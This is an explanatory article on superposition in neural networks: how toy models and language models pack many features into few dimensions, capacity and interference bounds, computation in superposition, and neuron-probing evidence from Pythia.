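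The shapes in the toy networks correspond to simple fractions:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Elhage and colleagues found these fractions when they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As they made the features rarer, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed at one half over a wide range of sparsity instead of shrinking smoothly, because the network kept arranging features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry was partly a peculiarity of their toy model, and later toy models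 have supported this.

### Which features get a dimension

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a fixed total that the network divides among features. When the loss is at its lowest, moving a little capacity from one feature to another can't reduce it further. Features that share dimensions must therefore all reduce the loss by the same amount for each small increase in capacity. Some features are so important that extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this even when they already fill a whole dimension, so each gets a dimension to itself. The network doesn't represent features for which even the first small amount of capacity would reduce the loss by less.

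This argument doesn't yet say how large the middle group is, or whether there is one. To find out, Scherlis and colleagues solved a different toy model, in which the network has to compute a single number, the weighted sum of the squares of all the features. It has fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares its input. The features are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of one. The expected loss is

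(*k* − 1) × the sum over features of (|*W*ᵢ|² − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 × the sum over pairs of different features of (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²,

where *v*ᵢ is the feature's importance and *k* is its kurtosis, the average fourth power of its value. Kurtosis is high for quantities that are usually near zero and occasionally very large. It is 3 for a normal distribution.

The formula again balances benefit against interference, but sparsity now affects only the benefit. A larger *k* increases the penalty for error in a feature's own contribution and leaves the penalty for overlap unchanged. Above a kurtosis of 3, each addition of capacity to a feature helps less than the one before, so it makes sense to spread capacity over many features. At 3 or below, spreading has no advantage, and the best allocation gives whole dimensions to the most important features and nothing to the others.

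If a feature is present with probability *p*, and its value when present is drawn uniformly from a range centered on zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5*p*). This exceeds 3 when *p* is below 0.6 and is 180 when *p* = 0.01.

Suppose a network has six features and three neurons, five of the features have importance 1, and *p* is 0.01. By Scherlis and colleagues' formulas, the network does not represent the sixth feature if its importance is below about 0.018, and gives it its own dimension if its importance is above about 2.5. Between those values, the feature shares dimensions with others. Making the features rarer would lower the first threshold but barely change the second.

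Those thresholds don't hold in the network of Elhage and colleagues. When Scherlis and colleagues trained that network with six features and three dimensions, a feature could stay in a shared dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. Features also share dimensions differently in the two models. The network of Elhage and colleagues splits its space into small blocks, often of two features in one dimension, and features in separate blocks don't interfere. In the squaring model, all the features that share are in one large block, so each neuron responds to many of them. The evidence is therefore stronger for the order, in which the most important features get whole dimensions and the least important get none, than for any particular threshold.

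Frequency affects this order in two ways, which we can see by giving A and B different probabilities, *p*_A and *p*_B, in the one-dimensional calculation. Dropping B now gives a loss of *Ip*_B/3, and sharing gives a loss of (1 + *I*)*p*_A*p*_B/6. Both losses are proportional to *p*_B, so B's frequency doesn't affect which is smaller. Sharing gives the smaller loss whenever *I* is greater than *p*_A/(2 − *p*_A), a threshold that falls as A becomes rarer.

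But storing B reduces the network's loss by an amount almost proportional to *p*_B. If many features could be stored opposite A, the network reduces its loss most by choosing one that is both frequent and important. Features for little-known people are therefore among the first that the network drops when it runs out of room.

Elhage and colleagues saw something similar with five features in two dimensions. When each feature was present on 5% of inputs, the five directions formed a pentagon. The other four moved away from a feature when it was made more frequent and closer to it when it was made rarer. Once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it, and the remaining four formed two opposite pairs.

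### Features that occur together

The calculation so far assumes that features are independent, so that both are present with probability *p*². Opposite directions cause errors only when both features are present, so for features that aren't independent we can replace *p*² with the actual probability *q* that they occur together. The expected error is then (1 + *I*)*q*/6. Two dog breeds that never appear in the same picture could share a dimension without any errors. If A and B are equally important and always occur together, *q* equals *p* and opposite directions are no better than dropping one of the features.

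It can be better for features that occur together to have directions that point the same way. Suppose A and B are always present together with the same value. If both have a weight of about 0.71, half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half from the other feature, so both readings are exactly right.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call this constructive interference and show that it occurs with real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the" and "of". Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a block of twenty consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained Elhage and colleagues' network to compress and rebuild these inputs.

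The word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members weren't frequent enough to get nearly independent dimensions. When the input contained only one of these words, the network recovered almost nothing of it. But in real passages, the network explained more than half of the variation in whether each word was present, because the surrounding words raised the output for that word. For "Beatles", they improved the result in 81% of the passages that contained it. ReLU and a negative bias kept the output at zero in many similar passages that didn't mention the band.

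The months formed a circle because January appears with December and February more often than with August. "December" also raised the reading for "Christmas", but if a passage mentioned all twelve months, as a table might, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

Prieto and colleagues found that, in a network with 800 dimensions, a purely linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, counting a word as recovered if the readout explained at least half of its variation. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout, and the remaining 5,400 or so apparently fell short of the threshold.

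Constructive interference makes features harder to count. The network usually recovers "Beatles" correctly, but partly from the words that appear with it, much as a model might identify a chess player from shared attributes such as nationality and period. Counting every word that the network recovers in context would therefore include some that it can't represent alone.

Prieto and colleagues also explain why this arrangement should appear when training includes weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so penalises long directions. A network that stores *n* features separately and relies on ReLU to remove interference needs *n* directions of about length one, so their squared lengths add up to about *n*. If correlated features support one another, the total can be as low as *m*.

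Related words formed clusters in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. The circle of months also disappeared in wider networks, as the months' directions moved closer to right angles with one another. Roman numerals kept their order up to greater widths than the months did, so one network can store the words in some groups separately while the words in other groups still overlap. Prieto and colleagues don't have a complete theory of when each arrangement occurs.

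### Weak and strong superposition

When some features are more frequent than others, a network could store only the most frequent ones, with little overlap, or nearly all of them, with overlap throughout. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) call the first case weak superposition and the second strong superposition. They found that the type of superposition determines how fast the loss falls as a network gets wider.

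They used nearly the same toy network, with up to 10,240 features. All errors counted equally, but the features differed in frequency. In many of the experiments, the feature at rank *i* had a probability proportional to 1/*i*^α, so a larger α made frequencies fall more steeply. Zipf's law corresponds to α = 1.

Liu and colleagues varied the weight decay to control the degree of superposition. Under strong decay, a direction stays at full length only if this lowers the loss enough to offset the penalty, and the network dropped the rarer features. When they reversed the decay so that it pulled every feature's direction towards length one at each step, the network represented nearly every feature. For a given width, networks with stronger superposition had lower losses.

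Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network drops and is proportional to their combined frequency. Widening the network therefore helps less when the next most frequent features are rare. If α is greater than 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/*m*^(α − 1). With Zipf's law, it falls very slowly. In the earlier example of a million people, a network that represented the top 20,000 people instead of the top 10,000 would reduce the dropped share of mentions from 32% to 27%, a relative drop of about 15%.

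Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference between the directions and falls as 1/*m*, where *m* is the width. Squared error is proportional to squared overlap, and Liu and colleagues note that the squared overlap of two random directions in *m* dimensions is 1/*m* on average. If we rotate the axes so that one direction lies along the first axis, the overlap is the other direction's first coordinate. That direction's *m* squared coordinates add up to one and are equally large on average, so each averages 1/*m*. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the loss.

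This held for several different frequency distributions, including some that didn't follow a power law. It stopped holding when frequencies fell very steeply. The network then kept the frequent features well apart, and most of the remaining loss came from rare features with large overlaps. In the experiments, the loss fell about as fast as 1/*m* or 1/*m*^(2(α − 1)), whichever was faster, so the change comes at α = 1.5. Liu and colleagues observed this rule and can explain it at both extremes, but they haven't derived it from the network's equations.

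Weight decay made the network drop features in Liu and colleagues' study, but made related features overlap more in Prieto and colleagues' study. Both changes reduce the total squared length of the directions. Liu and colleagues' features were independent, so the network had no helpful overlaps to use and could reduce that total only by shortening or dropping directions. A model trained on real text can reduce it either way, so we can't infer that a language model drops its rare features just because it was trained with weight decay. Liu and colleagues' measurements also suggest that language models are in the strong regime.

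### Storing features and computing with them

All the networks that rebuild their input have an easier task than a language model. They receive a finished list of features and have to output the same list. A language model starts from tokens, has to work out the features, and then has to use them to compute other things. Sharing could be worthwhile for storing features but not for computing with them, which is what neurons in the strict sense do.

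Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of many features. Computing each absolute value separately takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, and the network had too few neurons to do this for every feature. When the features were sparse, the network used some neurons for several features. In some cases one neuron wrongly raised the output for an unrelated feature, a second neuron lowered that output by more, and the final ReLU set the negative result to zero.

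Shi and colleagues review later experiments that show how easily such results can mislead. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the other 50, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues found that the setup had unintentionally mixed a little of each feature into the targets for the others, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

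Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the task without the mixing. With squared error, the network again handled only half the features. When they instead raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalises a few large errors much more than many small ones, the network spread its errors evenly and shared its neurons. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features.

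So squared error leads features to share neurons in a storage task but not always in a computing task, although it does in Scherlis and colleagues' squaring model. Language models train on a different loss, and there is no general rule yet for which tasks and losses lead to shared neurons.

Features can also share a neuron when a network has at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on how this happens. The random starting weights can tie several features to the same neuron by chance, and some training methods keep them there.

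The fixed list of features is the hardest assumption to relax. The loss rewards the network for recovering exactly the features on the list, so the network can't save room by describing sixteen coloured shapes with eight features. Even so, it may not store the intended features. Henighan and colleagues found that their tiny networks memorised training examples instead. The researchers also choose both *n* and *m*, which builds the shortage of dimensions into the experiment, so the toy networks can't show whether real text contains more useful features than a real layer has room for.

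## How many features can one layer hold?

If Llama 3.1 405B had a feature for each of a million people, its residual stream would hold about 60 of these features per dimension, on top of features for words, places and everything else. Whether a layer can hold that many depends on what "hold" means. There must be enough directions that barely overlap, and the next layer must be able to read the features back when many are present at once. Some layer also has to compute the features, and the weights have to contain the facts that go with them. The limit on directions is enormous, and people often quote it without considering the other requirements.

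As before, *n* is the number of features, *m* the number of dimensions, and *k* the number of features present at once.

### Room for directions

In *m* dimensions, only *m* directions can be perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. In 1984 William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that any *N* points can be placed in a space whose number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of *N*, while nearly preserving all distances between them. If the points are the tips of *n* perpendicular arrows, the result is *n* nearly perpendicular arrows in far fewer than *n* dimensions.

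Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a short argument of this kind. Choose each direction by tossing a coin for every coordinate, which becomes +1/√*m* or −1/√*m*. The overlap of two such directions is then an average of *m* coin tosses, and the probability that its size exceeds μ is at most 2*e*^(−*m*μ²/2). There are about *n*²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair overlaps by more than μ is at most

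*n*² × *e*^(−*m*μ²/2).

If this is below 1, a set of *n* directions with no larger overlap must exist. With a largest allowed overlap of 0.1, the formula guarantees about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions for Llama 3.1 405B (*m* = 16,384 dimensions) and about 60 million for Kimi K3 (7,168 dimensions). The result is very sensitive to the allowed overlap. Lowering the limit to 0.05 reduces the guarantee for Llama to about 28,000 directions.

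The overlaps can be small, but they can't all be zero, and there is a minimum for their total. Take the matrix *W*ᵀ*W* of overlaps between *n* directions of length one. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to *n*. At most *m* of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in *m* dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when those *m* eigenvalues are equal, and is then *n*²/*m*. This is also the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries. Subtracting the *n* ones on the diagonal gives

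total squared overlap ≥ *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m*.

The pentagon from the toy network, with five features in two dimensions, meets this bound exactly, with a total of 7.5.

For a million directions in 16,384 dimensions, the bound gives a typical overlap of at least 0.0077. Random directions have a typical overlap of 1/√*m*, or 0.0078, so even a perfect arrangement would hardly improve on a random one. The bound also hardly changes as *n* grows, rising only to 0.0078 for a billion directions.

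Small overlaps in a trained model are therefore poor evidence that training found a clever arrangement. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) measured the interference that remains with the best linear readout. For random directions, the interference was within 0.05% of the minimum. For 40 matrices from released models, most of them from sparse autoencoders, it was 0.6% to 20% above the minimum. For autoencoders trained in the same way on a model with random weights, it was within 0.7% of the minimum, so the excess seems to reflect what the trained models had learned.

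### Reading the features back

Tiny overlaps between features can add up. If *k* features are present and each raises the reading of an absent feature by μ, that reading is wrong by *k*μ. Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for one fixed set of linear readouts to recover every feature to within an error ε, on every input with at most *k* features present and feature values between −1 and 1.

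The interference stays below ε if all overlaps are below ε/*k*. Random directions achieve this at a width of about *k*² log *n*, multiplied by a constant that depends on ε. At a fixed *k*, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the width. But the constants matter, because with a million features and an allowed error of 0.5, the coin-toss argument requires a width of about 221*k*². Llama's 16,384 dimensions are then enough for only eight features at once, and a hundred would need about 2.2 million.

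A better arrangement can't improve much on this growth. Garg and colleagues proved that the width must be at least proportional to (*k*²/log *k*) × log(*n*/*k*). Their proof starts from the matrix of readings, whose entries show how strongly each readout responds to each feature. In a layer of width *m*, this matrix has rank at most *m*, and a low-rank matrix can't have large diagonal entries and tiny entries everywhere else. So if the layer is too narrow, every sizeable group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/*k*. With so many interfering pairs, some feature must have at least 2*k* others that disturb its reading. At least *k* of these shift the reading in the same direction, and an input that contains only *k* of them produces an error larger than ε.

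The proof concerns overlaps between readouts and feature directions, which can be different vectors. Garg and colleagues give a construction in which nearly all feature directions point the same way. They add one long vector to every feature direction and a different long vector, almost at right angles to the first, to every readout. The readouts still work because they barely respond to the vector that the features share. The construction fails if the readouts and feature directions must all have lengths close to one.

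Adding a bias and a ReLU does not remove the *k*² either. If a ReLU's output is positive exactly when a feature is present, the reading before the ReLU must already be higher on all inputs with the feature than on all inputs without it, so a plain threshold on that reading would work as well. This is consistent with the toy networks, where ReLU made sharing worthwhile, because those networks minimised an average error, which can be low even when a network fails on rare combinations.

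More elaborate decoders need much less width. In 2006 Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, and separately David Donoho, published the central results of compressed sensing, a method for reconstructing signals from few measurements. Their decoder considers every list of feature values that would produce the observed activations and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, such as random ones, it exactly recovers every list with *k* nonzero values out of *n* at a width proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*). For a hundred active features out of a million, *k* ln(*n*/*k*) is about 920, so a few thousand dimensions are enough even with a generous constant of proportionality.

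The activations have room for the information. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes about 1,470 bits, and 16,384 eight-bit numbers contain 131,072. But the decoder has to solve an optimisation problem for each input, whereas a neuron in the next layer only takes a dot product and applies its activation function. Several layers together might approximate such a decoder, but Garg and colleagues leave open what even a two-layer decoder could achieve.

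### A million features in 16,384 dimensions

The guarantees above cover the worst possible combination of features. A typical combination is much easier to read, because positive and negative interference partly cancel out.

Suppose that a million features have random directions in 16,384 dimensions and that *k* of them are present, each with value 1. The reading of an absent feature is the sum of *k* random overlaps, each with an average of zero and a variance of 1/*m*. Its standard deviation is therefore √(*k*/*m*). If the next layer counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, we can work out from the normal distribution how many of the absent features it will wrongly detect:

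| Features in total | Present at once | Width | Standard deviation of interference | Expected false detections per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 16,384 | 0.078 | 0.00008 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 16,384 | 0.078 | 0.08 |
| 1 million | 200 | 16,384 | 0.110 | 3 |
| 1 million | 300 | 16,384 | 0.135 | 110 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 16,384 | 0.247 | 21,000 |
| 1 million | 100 | 7,168 | 0.118 | 12 |

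With 100 features present, a false detection occurs on about one input in 13,000. Multiplying the total number of features by a thousand still leaves fewer than one false detection in ten inputs. But if 1,000 features are present instead of 100, the layer makes 21,000 false detections per input. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces these to about 26, but the layer then misses half of the features that are present.

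The number of features present at once, *k*, matters much more than the total, *n*, because the expected number of false detections is at most about *n* × *e*^(−*m*/(8*k*)). This bound falls below one when *k* is less than *m*/(8 ln *n*), which is 148 in the example and depends on the total only through its logarithm.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved both kinds of result for a readout with a bias and a ReLU. If features occur independently and their directions are well spread, the readout identifies exactly which features are present on nearly all inputs for *k* up to the order of *m*/log *n*. If it has to succeed on every input, *k* can only be of the order of √*m*. They also found the exact limit on *k* for the most even arrangement, in which every pair of directions has an overlap of the same size, though the sign may differ. With a million features and 16,384 dimensions, that limit would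 be 65, if such an arrangement exists at that size. Each overlap would be about 1/129 in size, so 66 present features could together raise the reading of an absent feature above one half, while the reading of a present feature could fall below one half.

The combinations of features in real text fall between random and worst-case. The players in a report on a chess tournament, for example, appear together because they have something in common, and if the features for those players have similar directions, their interference adds up instead of cancelling. Prieto and colleagues found that some of that interference can also help. Nobody knows the true *k* for a large model. Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 units per token on average. The training method partly determines that figure, but it is close to the range in which simple thresholds start to fail.

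### Computing new features

A neuron can also combine stored features. The neuron that responded to Michael Jordan but not to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan computed the logical AND of two features, "Michael" and "Jordan". In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions the stored vector needs for such neurons to compute the AND of every pair of features correctly, assuming random directions. For a million features with 100 present, their formulas give between about 21,000 and 29,000 dimensions. Reading the features individually with a threshold of 0.5 takes about 11,000.

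The width depends on the threshold and on what counts as success. Making the expected number of errors vanish is harder than making it unlikely that any error occurs. A single bad reading of "Jordan" causes errors in many of the ANDs that include it, so errors come in bursts, and a rare burst of thousands of errors raises the average a lot.

The stored vector is therefore not much of a limit. But this calculation uses a separate neuron for every AND, and a million features have half a trillion pairs. A real layer has to share its neurons among the things it computes and write the results back into a narrow vector.

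In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) used a counting argument to find a limit on such sharing. Suppose a network of a fixed design must be able to compute any list of a million ANDs, given the right parameters. A million ANDs can appear in 1,000,000! different orders, and each order needs different parameters. Telling the orders apart takes log₂(1,000,000!) bits, which is about 18.5 million, or 18.5 bits per AND. In general, computing *n*′ features takes on the order of *n*′ log *n*′ bits of parameters. Allowing mistakes on some inputs doesn't change this, and a somewhat weaker limit holds if the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

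If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a few layers with *m* × *m* weights each, *m*² must be at least proportional to *n*′ log *n*′. A network of width *m* can therefore compute at most on the order of *m*²/log *m* features. Doubling the width squares the number of nearly perpendicular directions but only about quadruples the number of features the network can compute.

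Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the limit, with about √*n*′ × log *n*′ neurons. It makes no errors, so any number of such networks can be chained together. But the construction assumes at most two input features are present at a time. For *k* features, the number of neurons needed rises by a factor of about *k* × 2^*k* × log *n*. With ten present, *k* × 2^*k* alone is more than 10,000, so we can learn little from the construction about models in which hundreds of features may be present.

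Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) seem to beat this limit in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. They connect each neuron to a random selection of the input features and give it a bias of −1, so it activates only if at least two of its features are present. To read the AND of two features, the next layer averages all the neurons connected to both. Other features sometimes activate these neurons too, but the average stays close to the right answer if few features are present. For a fixed *k*, reading the ANDs of all pairs of *n* features this way takes a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log *n*, or roughly as √*n* if the inputs are themselves in superposition.

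Shi and colleagues explain why the results don't contradict each other. "All pairs" is one fixed task, so the network's parameters don't have to specify which ANDs it computes, whereas Adler and Shavit's network must be able to handle any list. A language model needs only particular combinations of its features, such as the names of real people, and its parameters have to specify which ones. Adler and Shavit's limit therefore seems more relevant to knowledge about people, though strictly it applies to a whole family of tasks and not to any single one. The small neuron counts are also misleading at realistic sizes, because they depend on the eighth power of log *n*, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

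Hänni and colleagues also proved that suitable random layers make all the ANDs readable without any training. Being able to read the AND of two features from a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model computes it for a purpose.

These constructions show what some set of weights could do, but it is less clear whether training finds such weights. The dispute over the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions is an example. The mixing that Bhagat and colleagues found in Braun's task came from a connection that carried the input past the neurons, through a fixed random embedding with overlapping directions. The advantage vanished even when they continued training the already trained network without the mixing. But each of their curves came from a single training run, and they did not fully explain what the network had learned.

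The reply by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), gives stronger evidence, from a network trained on the fourth power of its errors. When they moved the pattern of activations that one feature produced to the neurons used by another, the largest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested. They also replaced the trained weights with a simplified version built from three numbers, and the loss rose by only 13%. The features used overlapping groups of neurons, similar to those in the construction by Hänni and colleagues. The outputs were too small, though, with slopes averaging 0.81 instead of the correct 1.

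Adler and colleagues reported in 2025 that small networks trained on ANDs also developed a mechanism from Adler and Shavit's construction, which routes inputs to a separate group of neurons for each output. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), another study of ANDs, a hidden layer narrower than the input makes it hard to tell computation in superposition from other ways of fitting many functions into few neurons. So trained networks can compute more functions than they have neurons, at least in a few small cases with a suitable loss.

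### Bits in the weights

Storing facts about a person also takes capacity, however the directions are arranged. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They trained models on biographies of invented people with randomly chosen birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. One person's details didn't help predict another's, so the models had to memorize them, and the researchers could calculate from the remaining loss how many bits each model had learned. The models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter, even after the researchers rounded every parameter to eight bits. They reached this limit after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, and had stored only about 1 bit per parameter after 100 times.

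In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random strings instead of facts. Random strings have no pattern to learn, and the researchers measured how much better than chance the models could predict the ones they had seen. As they added more strings, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure is plausibly higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's because the models only had to continue strings they had seen, while Allen-Zhu and Li required knowledge that a model could use in other tasks.

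Reserving a neuron for one person would leave more than 99.9% of its storage unused. A gated neuron in Llama 3.1 405B has 3 × 16,384 = 49,152 weights, which can store 98,304 bits at 2 bits per weight. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people takes up about 50 bits, so a single neuron's weights could hold the facts about some 2,000 such people. A million people would need 50 million bits, which is the capacity of about 500 neurons, whereas one neuron per person would take a million.

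Real people take more bits to store than invented ones with half a dozen attributes. If a person has 35 facts, the average in the first GPTKB crawl, and each takes 10 bits, a neuron's weights could still store about 280 people. GPT-4o-mini appears to store far fewer. If it has 8 billion parameters, the earlier estimate of 9,000 parameters per person means only five or six people for each neuron of Llama's size. But that estimate treated all the model's parameters as storage for the facts in the crawl, although the model also learned grammar, programming and other things. Little-known people also appear too rarely in training text to be stored at the full 2 bits per parameter. The least-mentioned of ten million people would have about 200 mentions in DeepSeek's training text, which is closer to the number of repetitions that gave 1 bit per parameter.

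The same calculation gives a rough upper limit on how many features a layer can compute. One feed-forward block of Llama 3.1 405B has 2.6 billion weights, or 5.2 billion bits at 2 bits per weight. By Adler and Shavit's count, that is enough to specify about 200 million ANDs, or nearly 4,000 per neuron in the block.

A single neuron can't answer questions about 2,000 people by itself, because it can only add a multiple of one output vector to the stream, which isn't enough to give them different birthplaces. To use the storage, a model has to spread each person over many neurons and have each neuron contribute to many people. A model gains from doing this when it is short of room, but it could leave weights idle if it had neurons to spare.

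## Do trained language models pack features this way?

Only experiments can show whether trained models spread their features over shared neurons this way. To confirm that a layer holds features in superposition, researchers would have to recover more features from the layer than it has dimensions and show that the model uses them.

Whether a model uses a feature is the hardest of these to establish. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, and the lowest two concern only whether a feature can be read from the activations. A classifier might read the day of the week from a layer's activations even if no later layer uses that information. To show that the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature's strength and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

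### Directions for tokens

Tokens are the easiest case because the features are already known. Liu and colleagues analysed the tokens' output vectors, which a model uses to score possible next tokens, in four families of open models (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5) with about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Every token had a nonzero vector, and the vocabularies were far larger than the number of dimensions. GPT-2 XL, for example, has 50,257 tokens and 1,600 dimensions, or about 31 token vectors per dimension.

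The average squared overlap between two tokens' vectors was roughly 1/*m*, where *m* is the width, as in the toy network under strong superposition. These measurements were too noisy for Liu and colleagues to fit a curve to them. They did fit one to the models' losses on four collections of text:

loss = *C*/*m*^α + a constant for each model family and collection.

The best-fitting value of α was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width. The toy network predicted an α of 1, which would remove half. The α inferred from published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, was 0.88 ± 0.06.

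The model uses token directions for every prediction, and they outnumber its dimensions because engineers choose a vocabulary larger than the width. The directions therefore have to overlap, whatever the model learns. An output matrix with random weights would also have no zero-length vectors and an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so these measurements are weak evidence of how the model represents anything other than tokens.

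The fitted exponent has other possible explanations. Wider models in these families also tend to have more layers, and when Liu and colleagues gave width and depth separate terms, they got exponents of 0.98 for width and 1.15 for depth. They also cite an earlier theory that predicts the same 1/*m* from redundancy, where many neurons do the same job with independent errors, so adding neurons cancels more of the error. That theory mainly describes networks with more neurons than they need, the opposite of superposition. An exponent near 1 therefore fits the idea that models pack features tightly but can't establish it.

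### "Social security" across three neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for features inside the feed-forward blocks with sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. A sparse probe is limited to a few neurons, so a successful one also shows where the information is. The team probed seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features, including languages, parts of speech and facts about people.

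Twenty-one of these features were compound words such as "social security", which means something different from "social" and "security" separately. The model receives the two words as separate tokens and has to combine them to represent the phrase. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that responded to the whole phrase but not to either word in other combinations. They found many individual neurons that did this almost perfectly.

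On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and also to part of "International Covenant". The texts that activate a neuron most strongly can hide this variety. In a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of that neuron's top 20 examples came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Three of these neurons, all in one layer, each responded to "social security" and to many other phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

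This arrangement suits two-token phrases because exactly one ends at each position in a text, so two phrases never need the same neurons at the same position. It could also represent far more phrases than a layer has neurons. The 8,192 neurons in a layer of the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters form about 92 billion different groups of three, although the layer couldn't use all these groups reliably because many of them share neurons.

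Gurnee and colleagues tested only 21 phrases, far fewer than the number of neurons in a layer. But if each phrase uses three neurons, a layer represents more phrases than it has neurons when the average neuron helps represent more than three phrases. The neurons they examined seem to help represent many more than three, but may not be typical, because the team chose each one for responding to a phrase on its list.

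The layers' weights provide some indirect evidence about the other neurons. If 100 features had directions evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring directions would be only 3.6 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.998. To output 1 for its own feature and 0 for the neighbours, a ReLU neuron would need input weights with a length of about 507 and a bias of about −506. If the features were at right angles, a length of 1 and no bias would be enough. Large weights with large negative biases are therefore a sign of crowded features. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of each neuron's input weights by its bias and found that this sign was much stronger in roughly the first quarter of the layers, where they had found the phrase neurons.

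### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Rotating features away from the neurons' axes can make neurons polysemantic without superposition, as in the example of French and dogs. But rotation seems unlikely to explain the "social security" result, because an arbitrary rotation would spread each feature thinly over thousands of neurons, so any three neurons would carry little of the signal.

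Neurons may also become polysemantic by chance. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that a constant fraction of the collisions between features in the random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons, even when there are more neurons than features. Regularisation (a penalty on large weights or activations) or noise in the neurons can keep these features together during training.

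If 1,000 features each land on one of 10,000 neurons at random, about 50 pairs of features collide on the same neuron. With as many features as neurons, about 26% of neurons have two or more features, but only about 0.4% have five or more. Chance could therefore easily explain a neuron that responds to two or three unrelated things, like the one in a vision model that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. But it is a poor explanation for neurons that each respond to a huge variety of phrases, unless there are more phrases than neurons.

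Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a third cause in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They found it while trying to train models without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things. To explain this, they consider a neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together and that each predict a different next token.

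If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three tokens. Its average loss is (3/4) × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, even though nobody could tell from its activation which of the two features is present.

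This layer has more features than neurons but fails the recovery condition. The phrase neurons meet this condition because the combination of three identifies "social security". Gurnee and colleagues' evidence for recovery therefore holds against all three objections, at least for the phrases they tested. A probe can't show whether later layers read the phrases from the same neurons.

Researchers can also mistake a combination of features for superposition. Suppose that no single neuron identifies living female footballers but three neurons together do. The three could be polysemantic neurons that share the feature, or monosemantic neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football". Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for people's gender and for whether they were alive. They also found neurons that seemed to represent particular kinds of athlete, but most of these responded to anything connected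 with the sport, and the apparent ice hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

### Neurons for French and Go

The toy networks gave each of the most important features its own dimension, and Pythia seems to do something similar. In its middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to a general context, such as French text, US patent documents or code in the programming language Go. One neuron responded to the word "return" only in Go, although most programming languages use it.

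The researchers fixed the activation of such neurons at zero and measured the effect on the model's predictions. Removing the French neuron from the smallest model raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so the largest may well have other neurons that also detect French.

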